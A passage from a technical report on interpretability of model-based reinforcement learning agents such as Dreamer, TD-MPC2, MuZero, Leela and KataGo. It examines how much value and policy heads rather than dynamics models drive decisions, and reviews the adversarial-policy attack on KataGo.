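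$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{14}(\gamma\lambda)^k \approx 0.003 \times 10.54 \approx 3.2\%$$

The critic supplies the other 96.8% of the return. Its estimate for the last imagined state makes up 46.6%, and its estimates for the 14 earlier states make up 50.2%.

Imagined rewards make up a much larger share of the return when a reward falls inside the rollout and little follows it. The robot's prize comes on the third step and ends the episode. With an accurate critic, the reward predictor supplies $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of the return for turning right. The rest comes from the critic's estimates for the squares along the way.

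| What happens in the imagined rollout | Share from imagined rewards, λ = 1 | Share at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward at every step, forever | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| One reward on the 3rd step, none after | 100% | 90% |
| One reward on the 10th step, none after | 100% | 63% |
| One reward on the 15th step, none after | 100% | 49% |
| No reward until after the rollout | 0% | 0% |

Minecraft mostly fits the last row. The agent gets 1 point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, once per episode, and gains or loses 0.01 for each heart of health it regains or loses. It acts 20 times a second, so a 15-step rollout covers three quarters of a second, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond. Nearly all rollouts must therefore contain no new item, and their returns consist of the critic's estimates, apart from the small rewards and penalties for health.

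These shares describe a single target. The critic learned its estimates from earlier targets that also contained rewards, so an accurate critic is a summary of rewards, built up over many updates. But even with a readable dynamics model and reward predictor, a person could check only the 3.2% and would have to trust the critic for the other 96.8%.

### What the actor learns from the critic

The actor's training loss is

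$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R^{\lambda}_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right)\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\right]$$

The difference $R^{\lambda}_t - v_t$ is the advantage, or how much better the imagined future turned out than the critic predicted. Training makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The symbol sg means that training treats the fraction as a fixed number, so the whole imagined future affects the actor through one number per action.

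$S$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. Dividing by $S$ lets the same settings work in games with thousands of points and games with only a few. When $S$ is below 1, the returns are left unscaled, because scaling them up would amplify noise when rewards are rare.

As with MuZero's leaf values, the critic's share of the return isn't its share of the influence, because the actor learns only from the advantage. While the episode continues, the advantage equals a sum of one-step surprises:

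$$R^{\lambda}_t - v_t = \sum_k (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t$$

In the game that always gives 1 point, each surprise is $1 + 332.3 - 333.3 = 0$. The critic's large estimates cancel, so the actor has nothing to learn. In a Minecraft rollout with no reward, the surprises come only from changes in the critic's estimate. If a few steps towards a tree raise that estimate, the critic alone makes the actor more likely to walk towards trees.

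Suppose the actor is still equally likely to turn left or right at the junction. With Dreamer's discount factor, turning right is worth 4.97 and turning left 1, so an accurate critic values the junction at about 2.99. An imagined right turn has an advantage of about +1.99 and a left turn about −1.99. After enough updates, the actor nearly always turns right, the critic's value for the junction rises to nearly 4.97, and the advantage of a right turn shrinks to almost nothing. That advantage no longer reveals the comparison the actor learned from. To recover it, an analyst has to imagine the left turn again, using a critic that may have changed since.

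The actor's probabilities don't show how much return was at stake either. The entropy $\mathrm{H}$ is highest when all actions are equally likely, and its weight $\eta$ is only 0.0003. Ignoring the 1% uniform part, if training balanced the two terms exactly, the odds between two actions would be $e^{\Delta/\eta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their normalised returns. A difference of 0.0001 gives odds of 1.4 to 1, and 0.001 gives 28 to 1. The robot would therefore turn right with almost the same probability for a prize of 1.1 points as for one of 5.

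The actor also affects what the dynamics model learns. Jones and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with several image encoders and found that the reward loss settled within about 50,000 steps, while the dynamics loss took roughly 150,000. They attributed the difference to the improving policy, which keeps reaching new parts of the environment. A dynamics model is probably most reliable along the paths the actor already prefers, and less reliable along the alternatives that an explanation would compare them with. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) that success at the task does not guarantee accurate rollouts.

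When a DreamerV3 robot turns right at a junction, a readable world model would show whether the agent's state correctly placed it there and what each turn would lead to. It would not show whether the actor turned right because of the prize or would turn right at any junction.

### Dreamer 4 starts from a copy of human play

DreamerV3 starts with an untrained actor and learns from its own play. Dreamer 4, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduced in September 2025, starts with 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings by hired players. It first learns a world model from these recordings, then trains a policy to predict what the players did (behaviour cloning). Reinforcement learning comes last and uses only imagined rollouts.

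*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares this recipe to that of large language models, which also learn from large human datasets before reinforcement learning.

In the last stage, the world model stays fixed and only the policy and the value head change. A frozen copy of the cloned policy remains in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s) - \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}]$$

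$\mathcal{D}^+$ holds the imagined states in which the return at least matched the critic's estimate, and $\mathcal{D}^-$ holds the others. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives both groups equal weight. The last term, with $\beta = 0.3$, penalises the policy for moving away from the clone. If the policy puts all its probability on one action, the penalty is $0.3 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.21$ when the clone gave that action 50%, and $0.3 \times \ln 100 \approx 1.38$ when the clone gave it 1%. The policy can still depart from human play, but it needs a stronger or more consistent training signal to adopt an action that the players rarely took.

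The loss uses only the sign of the advantage, so an action that beat the critic's estimate by 0.01 counts as much as one that beat it by 10. A small error in the value head can flip that sign, and the update then lowers the action's probability as strongly as it would have raised it. In DreamerV3, the same error would change the update only slightly.

Over 1,000 test episodes each, the cloned policy and the final agent compare as follows:

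| Item obtained | Cloned policy | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The clone could already do the early steps, and imagination training mainly made it faster at them, cutting the average time to a stone pickaxe from 8.9 to 6.7 minutes. For the iron pickaxe and the diamond, imagination training made the agent much more likely to succeed. The explanation of an action may therefore depend on how far into the game it occurs.

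The frozen copy, which DreamerV3 lacks, lets an analyst compare the probabilities that the clone and the final policy give to an action, since both take the same input. If the clone gave it 60% and the final policy gives it 62%, what the players did in similar situations explains most of the decision. If the probability rose from 2% to 70%, the imagined rollouts and the value head explain most of it. The comparison only locates the source, though, because the clone is also a network and doesn't contain the players' reasons.

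Part of the explanation lies outside the agent. During the tests, the researchers gave it a fixed list of 25 instructions, beginning with mining logs and ending with mining diamonds. The agent chops wood before it looks for iron because wood comes first on the list.

Dreamer 4's world model is unusually easy to inspect. A person can play inside it with mouse and keyboard, and human players completed 14 of 16 set tasks that way, although the model retains only 9.6 seconds of context and sometimes changes items in the inventory. To examine one decision, such as a swing of the axe, a person could start from the same frame and try a different action. But to keep the predictions sound, the designers let the current task influence them only through the agent's actions. As a result, even inspecting the whole world model would not reveal what the agent was trying to do.

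### TD-MPC2 plans three steps and uses both heads

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent that does plan when it acts. The agent is designed for continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated dog, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts it among the strongest of this kind as of the mid-2020s.

TD-MPC2 considers plans of three steps. It draws 512 candidates, of which 24 come from its policy network and the rest from a bell curve around its current best guess. The dynamics model runs each candidate forward, and the agent scores it:

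$$\text{score} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 Q(z_3, a_3)$$

The first three terms are predicted rewards. $Q$ is the value head, which in this design takes both a state and an action. The agent shifts the bell curve towards the 64 best candidates and repeats the process, six times for most bodies. It then draws its next action from the final curve and plans again at the next step.

For a constant reward, the three predicted rewards supply $1 - \gamma^3$ of the score, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the value head supplies the rest. Hansen and colleagues set the discount factor according to episode length. It is 0.99 on the DMControl tasks, so the rewards supply 3.0% of the score. On the shorter Meta-World tasks it is 0.95, and they supply 14.3%.

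Small differences in the value head's estimates can easily decide between plans. Suppose that with $\gamma = 0.99$ one three-step plan earns 0.9 at each step and ends in a state valued at 80, while another earns 0.7 at each step and ends in a state valued at 81. The second plan wins, with a score of 80.67 to 80.30. If the value head overestimated the second plan's final state by half a percent, the first plan should have won.

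The policy network matters more than its 24 candidates suggest. The value head's training target is

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1}))$$

where $p$ is the policy network and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly changing copy of the value head. The value at the end of a plan is therefore an estimate of what would follow if the policy network took over from there. In reality it never takes over, because the agent plans again at every step. Even an accurate value head would describe a future somewhat different from the one the agent will have.

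TD-MPC2's dynamics model has no decoder, but unlike MuZero's, it is trained to make each predicted state match the encoding of the real next observation. If someone made its predictions readable, they would show more about a single action than Dreamer's model can, because the agent used them to choose that action. A person could see where the model predicted each candidate plan would put the dog's legs after three steps, and whether it predicted a stumble within that time. The predictions would not show why the value head rated one final posture above another. The executed action also might not be among the candidates, because the agent sampled it from a distribution fitted to many of them.

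## Measuring how much the heads matter by removing or replacing them

To find out how much a part of a trained agent matters, researchers remove it, or swap it for a better or worse one, and measure how the score changes. A log can't replace these experiments because it shows which numbers the agent used in a decision, but not how well it would have done without them.

### The tests and what each one isolates

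The simplest test is to switch off MuZero's search and sample each action from the policy prior. The dynamics model, reward predictor and value head then play no part in the choice, so the drop in score measures their combined contribution at decision time, but not how much each one contributes.

Giving every action the same prior probability (a uniform prior) tests how much the search relies on the prior. To test the value head, researchers replace its output with the result of a random rollout. From each leaf of the tree, the program continues inside the dynamics model with random actions and adds up the predicted rewards. This also changes what the number means, because a random rollout estimates the total reward for a player that acts at random, such as the robot that tosses a coin at the junction.

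Researchers can also replace the learned dynamics model with the true simulator. Any mistakes the agent still makes then come from the heads or from a search that was too short.

| Test | Learned parts still in use | What the change in score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Act from the prior alone | policy prior | everything search adds when the agent acts |
| Search with a uniform prior | dynamics model, reward predictor, value head | the prior's guidance |
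| Random rollouts for the value head | policy prior, dynamics model, reward predictor | the value head's estimates |
| True simulator for the learned model | policy prior, value head | errors in the learned dynamics |

All of these tests compare average scores over many episodes, so they can miss changes in individual decisions. If search switched the robot from a grey corridor to an equally good blue one, the score would stay the same.

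### Switching off the search

Hamrick and colleagues trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks. Three were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. They chose two more, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9x9 board, because people think of both as planning problems. The other three were control tasks in simulation, which involved making a cheetah run, making a humanoid stand up, and swinging up and balancing a double pendulum called Acrobot. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

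The variants differ in where they use search. During training, search can compute the policy network's targets and choose the actions that produce the training data. At test time, it can choose the agent's actions.

| Variant | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step of lookahead | prior | prior | 46.7% |
| Data | one step of lookahead | search | prior | 66.7% |
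| Learn | full search | prior | prior | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | full search | search | prior | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | search | search | 100% |

An agent that trains with full search and then plays from its prior alone still reaches a median of 90.3% of full performance. Hamrick and colleagues also evaluated finished agents separately on seven of the tasks, excluding Go, and found that search at test time added 7.4 percentage points.

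The median covers very different cases, as the raw scores show:

| Task | Full MuZero | Prior alone at test time | Prior alone, as % of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 620 | 203 | 32.6 |
| 9x9 Go, games won | 72% | 40% | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 788 | 692 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 97% | 85% | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 886 | 840 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8 |
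| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3 |

The exceptions are Acrobot, where the agent loses two thirds of its score without search, and Go, where it goes from winning most of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, to losing most of them. In Sokoban, the agent keeps 88.1% of its full performance without search, but the share of puzzles it fails to solve rises from 3% to 15%. In Hero, search at test time makes no difference to the median score.

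Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast when they varied the number of simulations. They tested trained agents on all 57 Atari games with searches shorter and longer than the 50 simulations used in training. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. The agents still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. In Go, playing strength kept rising with thinking time up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Throughout that range, MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that longer searches help less in Atari because the models are less accurate there.

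Hamrick and colleagues found that more search can hurt trained agents. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the normal budget, possibly because errors build up along longer imagined sequences.

He et al. found that search had a larger effect. They trained smaller agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and Atari Breakout. In all three, agents that searched did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training. The results may differ partly because Hamrick et al. compared scores at the end of training, when the policy network may have little left to learn from search.

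How an agent samples its actions also affects the comparison. Late in training on Cart Pole, He and colleagues set MuZero's temperature to 0.25, which makes the agent pick the most-visited action nearly every time. If the prior and the visit counts were both split 90% to 10% between two actions, sampling from the prior would select the less likely action one time in ten, while sampling from the visit counts at that temperature would select it about once in 6,600. Search would then look better than the prior even though it had changed nothing. In Breakout the temperature stayed at 1, so this can't explain the gap there.

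### The true simulator with the same heads

A simulator gives the search correct dynamics, and a readable model could at best do the same. If bad dynamics were holding MuZero back, the simulator should help a lot. Hamrick and colleagues found that it added a median of only about 2 points over the normal agent, whether the search used 25, 125 or 625 simulations.

In Ms. Pacman, by contrast, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain is probably unfair, because the simulator's state determines when the ghosts stop being edible, and the few frames of video the agent receives don't show this.

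A test with breadth-first search relies much more on the value head. Breadth-first search expands every action at one depth before it goes deeper. The version that Hamrick and colleagues used ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value found. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the true simulator, when the value head was the only learned part the search used. Sokoban has five actions, so five expansions are enough to give each action a value. Choosing the action with the highest value after those five expansions was much worse than following the prior with no search.

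Hamrick and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between the heads. The value head learns mostly from states the agent visits, so its errors are likely to be larger after actions that the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search explores all of those actions.

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the action with the highest prior is worth 0.8 and the value head estimates this correctly. Four other actions are worth 0.6 each, but the value head's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of the four then has a 16% chance of being estimated above 0.8, so in half of such positions the search picks one of them instead. If those four actions have a prior of 0.01 each, MuZero's normal search, which uses the pUCT rule, never tries them in 50 simulations, so it avoids this mistake. A low prior can therefore keep the search from acting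 on bad estimates, although in the earlier example it kept the search from finding the best action.

However, the breadth-first test changes both the prior and the way values are passed up the tree. It passes up the highest value, whereas MuZero passes up an average. Taking the highest of several noisy values favours overestimates, which probably causes some of the collapse.

Correct dynamics also did little to help agents in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the simulator helped more than searching with the learned model, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the task directly, and started to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the dynamics were correct, they attribute the fall to errors in the value head and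 the prior. They also point out that an agent whose heads don't generalise to a new situation does badly even with a good model, while it is unclear why an agent whose heads do generalise needs the model there.

In five of the tasks, Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to predict future observations, which makes the model easier for a person to check. The agents started learning sooner in four of them. In Acrobot, the variant that used search only to compute training targets now earned some reward, having earned none before. Otherwise, the final scores and the pattern across variants hardly changed, so the more legible model did not measurably reduce the agents' reliance on the heads.

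### Searching without the prior

He and colleagues looked more closely at where MuZero's learned model is accurate. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $r$ that the environment would really give with the rewards $\hat{r}$ that the model predicted:

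$$\text{error} = \left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \big( r_{t+k} - \hat{r}_{t+k} \big) \right|$$

The value head doesn't appear in this formula, so any error comes from the representation function, the dynamics model or the reward predictor.

When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew as they got longer. He et al. then took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error, in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined.

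They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later, so a longer search in an early model probably wouldn't have found those policies.

Next, He and colleagues removed the value head and scored leaves with random rollouts, limited to a planning horizon of 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They tested this search with both the learned and the true model, and with both the learned and a uniform prior. With the learned model and a uniform prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

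Restoring the learned prior helped. With enough simulations, search then beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with that from using the true model. In Breakout, search never beat the prior alone, although the normal Breakout agent, whose search uses the value head, beat its prior. Search in Breakout therefore seems to benefit more from the value head than from the learned dynamics. The experiment can't rule out a weaker interpretation, that 32 steps of random play is a poor way to score a Breakout position.

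It also can't show how a uniform prior would do with the value head in place, because He and colleagues removed the value head from every version of this search. The closest evidence is the breadth-first test, in which the search kept the value head and also did badly.

The learned prior made a bigger difference to searches with the learned model than with the true one, except in Breakout. With the learned model, adding simulations did not quickly close the gap between searches with and without the prior, though it should have if the prior only saved time by pointing to good actions. He and colleagues suspected that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. They checked this on Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. Searches guided by the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than searches with a uniform prior, and the model's errors along the imagined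 paths were smaller.

So the accuracy of MuZero's model depends on the prior. If someone inspects the model only on paths from the agent's own searches, it will look more accurate than it is. Its predictions are least reliable for actions the agent passed over, and the same is probably true of Dreamer's model. He et al. caution that their results apply to MuZero's training method and may not carry over to agents that also learn to predict observations.

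### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

Dreamer has no search to switch off when it acts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead measured how accurate successful agents' models are. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks, with four training runs for each setup. LeWM learns a dynamics model from recorded episodes, with no rewards, value head or policy network, and a separate planner uses the model to choose actions.

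To test a model, they rolled it forward through a recorded sequence of actions. They then compared the predicted state $\hat{z}_H$ after $H$ steps with the state $z_H$ that the encoder computed from the real observations. They call the score latent rollout consistency:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum (z_H - \hat{z}_H)^2}{\sum (z_H - \bar{z}_H)^2}$$

The sums run over all test episodes and all the numbers in the state, and $\bar{z}_H$ is the average state across episodes. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that always predicted the average would score 0%. These are some of their results on CartPole, where the agent has to swing the pole up before balancing it:

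| System and input | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true physical state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When TD-MPC2 used an image as input, its 30-step predictions were barely better than guessing the average, but it earned almost the same reward as before. With three images and no velocities, its predictions scored 29.6% at ten steps. DreamerV3's scored 63.8% at ten steps when it learned from images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report that both kinds of agent can solve their tasks despite very inaccurate rollouts.

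LeWM, by contrast, has a far more accurate model but earns far less reward. Accurate predictions over thirty steps aren't enough to plan the whole swing-up, because thirty steps cover less than a second and swinging up the pole takes longer. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, but its value head adds an estimate of all later reward, which LeWM's planner lacks.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two explanations for why some agents succeed with poor models. Training for a task may allow shortcuts that work without accurate dynamics, or the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that compensates for the model's errors. Both are hypotheses, because the researchers didn't remove or alter any agent's heads.

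Another of their experiments gives some support for compensation, but also a reason to doubt it. They built a CartPole planner that had no heads and searched with the true simulator. When they added noise to the dynamics, the reward and the consistency score both fell, so wrong dynamics do reduce reward when there are no heads. When they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder instead, the consistency score collapsed, but the reward could stay high. Small errors in the starting state grew over the rollout, but the planner started again from a new observation at each decision. A system can therefore get high reward with poor rollouts even when it has no heads to compensate for them.

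The test was also harder than what the agents face in practice. Its actions came from a random process designed to cover many states, and if He and colleagues' finding for MuZero holds here too, models tend to be worse on actions their agent wouldn't take. TD-MPC2 never uses a 30-step prediction, and DreamerV3 uses 16-state rollouts in training and none when it acts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that every such model fails.

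### The prior learned from search

A prior may play well without search only because search trained it. If so, a small drop in score when search is removed at test time wouldn't mean that the dynamics model is irrelevant. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), which uses this kind of search for decisions under time pressure, describes the training loop as expert iteration, in which imitating the search improves the prior, which then guides the next round of search. Schrittwieser and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their Atari results, writing that the raw policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search".

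In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, planning with the model helped mostly by improving the networks during training. The One-Step and Learn+Data agents both act from the prior at test time and differ only in how they were trained, but their median scores are 46.7% and 90.3%, a gap of 43.6 points. Search at test time adds another 9.7 points.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions without planning. With the same network size and amount of training, it learned more slowly than standard MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The two versions differed in their heads and training objectives as well as in search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

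In Go, the prior alone never played as well as search did. Longer searches kept improving play by a wide margin throughout training, so the model and the value head still directly affect many of a finished agent's moves.

The searches that train the prior don't need to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training and still got reasonable priors, even in Sokoban and Go. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained an effective agent with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. Go has no rewards before the game ends, so a two-step search there trains the prior largely on the value head's estimates of positions one or two moves ahead.

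He et al. speculate that the model's main contribution may be extra computation rather than foresight. Running the dynamics function a few times before reading off a value or a policy lets the network compute more, much as extra layers would. The model could therefore improve the heads without predicting the environment accurately.

The objection is right that the dynamics model helped shape the prior, but earlier versions of the model did most of the shaping. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' setup, the program that generated games loaded new network weights every 1,000 steps over a million training steps, so about 1,000 versions of the model contributed. A comparison across training by He and colleagues suggests that these versions would evaluate the same policy differently.

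Searching a position again with a uniform prior can test whether the finished model still supports the prior's choice of action. If the search picks the same action, the current model and value head support that choice, though this doesn't prove that the prior learned the action for that reason. If the search picks a different action, the prior may reflect an old mistake, or the search may have followed unlikely actions into states where the model and value head are wrong. Playing out both actions in the real environment, where possible, would help distinguish these explanations.

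## Chess and Go programs, whose dynamics are already transparent

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo have no learned dynamics model because their programmers gave them the rules of the game. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method, and KataGo is a similar open-source program for Go. All three still have a value head and a policy prior, which their search combines in much the same way as MuZero's does. They show how much of a decision stays unexplained even when the dynamics are perfect and anyone can read them.

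DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. Everything AlphaZero had learned about chess beyond the rules was in its network's weights.

### What an observer can read from the search tree

Like MuZero, Leela stores a prior, a visit count and an average value for each move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes. Following the most visited move at each level gives the main line, the continuation Leela's search favours for both sides. The visit counts show how much of the search went to each alternative, and the leaf values show which continuations made a move look good or bad. Unlike the hidden states in MuZero's tree, every node is a chess position that an observer can set up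 on a board.

Leela also gives checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule their exact scores, whereas MuZero uses its value head even for these positions. This makes it possible to separate how much of a move's value comes from the rules and how much comes from Leela's value head. Suppose 200 simulations pass through a move, 150 of them end in checkmate (a score of 1), and the other 50 stop at positions that the value head scores at 0.2 on average. The move's value is 0.8, of which 0.75 comes from the rules and 0.05 from the value head. In an opening position, hardly any simulations reach the end of the game, so nearly all of the value comes from the value head.

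The explanation stops at those leaves. A simple program that counted 3 points for a knight and 1 for a pawn might score a leaf at 2, and an observer could trace the 2 to a knight won for a pawn. If Leela's main line ends in a position with a value of 0.31, the observer can check that each move on the way was legal and sensible, but the rules of chess don't explain the 0.31, because they score only finished games.

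*Chess AI* (2021) describes a search tree that is easy to read but wrong. Leela searched 60 million positions in a puzzle where one side can force checkmate, but it didn't find the mate and gave that side at most a 5.9% chance of winning. In the tree, 92.5% of the positions came after one capture, and only 7.4% came after the check that starts the mate. The prior was 15.8% for the capture and 7.4% for the check, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The visits were split more than 12 to 1, so the prior can explain only part of the neglect. The rest came from low values along the mating line, in which a side already behind in material sacrifices a bishop. Those values would not have improved until the search reached checkmate.

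### How strong the networks are without search

The networks can also play without search, by choosing the move with the highest prior or the highest value. The rules then only exclude illegal moves.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Taken literally, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network was still strong by human standards. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) compares its rating with the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo version that beat the professional Fan Hui.

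"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates the strength of the best KataGo network of mid-2022. Without search, the network has an estimated rating of about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The estimate rises to about 3,060 with 8 simulations per move and about 4,500 with 512. It combines results between different programs and assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The paper's own attack on KataGo violates that assumption, but the estimate roughly agrees with the ranks of similar networks on a public Go server.

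*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce the judgements of a strong search-based chess engine. The network learned a value function and, playing without search, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess. The paper also tested a policy. Search still helped to produce the network's skill, as it did with MuZero's prior.

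Leela's networks have reached a similar level. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using only Leela's policy network had Lichess ratings above 2,600, and that the strongest Leela networks did better than the network by Ruoss and colleagues on tactical puzzles. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team designed a network for playing strength instead of imitation. In one test position, it found the only drawing move and correctly rated the position as a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break.

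*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level with its policy alone. Its 5–0 record against a human rated above 2,100 is weak evidence of this, since grandmasters are usually rated 2,500 or more. Programs that also use search remain much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3,444 for Leela with search and 3,652 for Stockfish, on a computer rating list whose scale differs from Lichess's.

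A readable dynamics model therefore explains almost nothing about how these networks choose moves at a professional or grandmaster level without search. Searching with the exact rules makes them much stronger, but the search also relies on the value head at nearly every leaf.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for ways to beat KataGo that didn't require playing Go well. They trained another program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had its own small network and its own search. To predict KataGo's reply to a move, the search sampled one from KataGo's policy network. The adversary could run this network but had no access to its weights. The researchers started it against early versions of KataGo without search, moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose, and finished against the best version running 131,072 simulations per move.

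A first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, a second adversary found a different weakness. Its training took about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. These are its results against KataGo without the hand-written rule:

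| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games, the last two figures could be off by ten points or more. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move that a human beginner might find, but it plays elsewhere.

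The value head is badly wrong in these games. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, one with a closed ring and one with a gap. The safe groups and best moves were the same in both positions, but many versions of the network evaluated them very differently. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information around the ring and counts the same liberties several times. The network's input already includes liberty counts.

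The adversary is a weak player that loses to amateurs and ranked among novices on the Go server KGS. But a strong human player can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot then available on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other people have since used the same method against several more programs.

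### Why the rules gave no warning

Everyone involved knew the rules of Go. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before, and they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary.

The rules determine the correct value of every position, which is the result of perfect play from there. Finding a wrong value requires working out that result and comparing it with the network's output. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and nobody can work out the result for most of them. Checking positions from ordinary games would not have helped much either, because rings rarely occur in them. KataGo had probably learned so little about rings from playing against itself for the same reason.

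Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct value. A chess position and its mirror image must have the same value if nobody can castle, and a forced move shouldn't change the evaluation. If two values that should match differ, at least one is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests Leela for this kind of consistency on 400,000 positions from a game database. Such a check would probably miss the ring, though, since a network that overrates a ring is likely to overrate its mirror image too.

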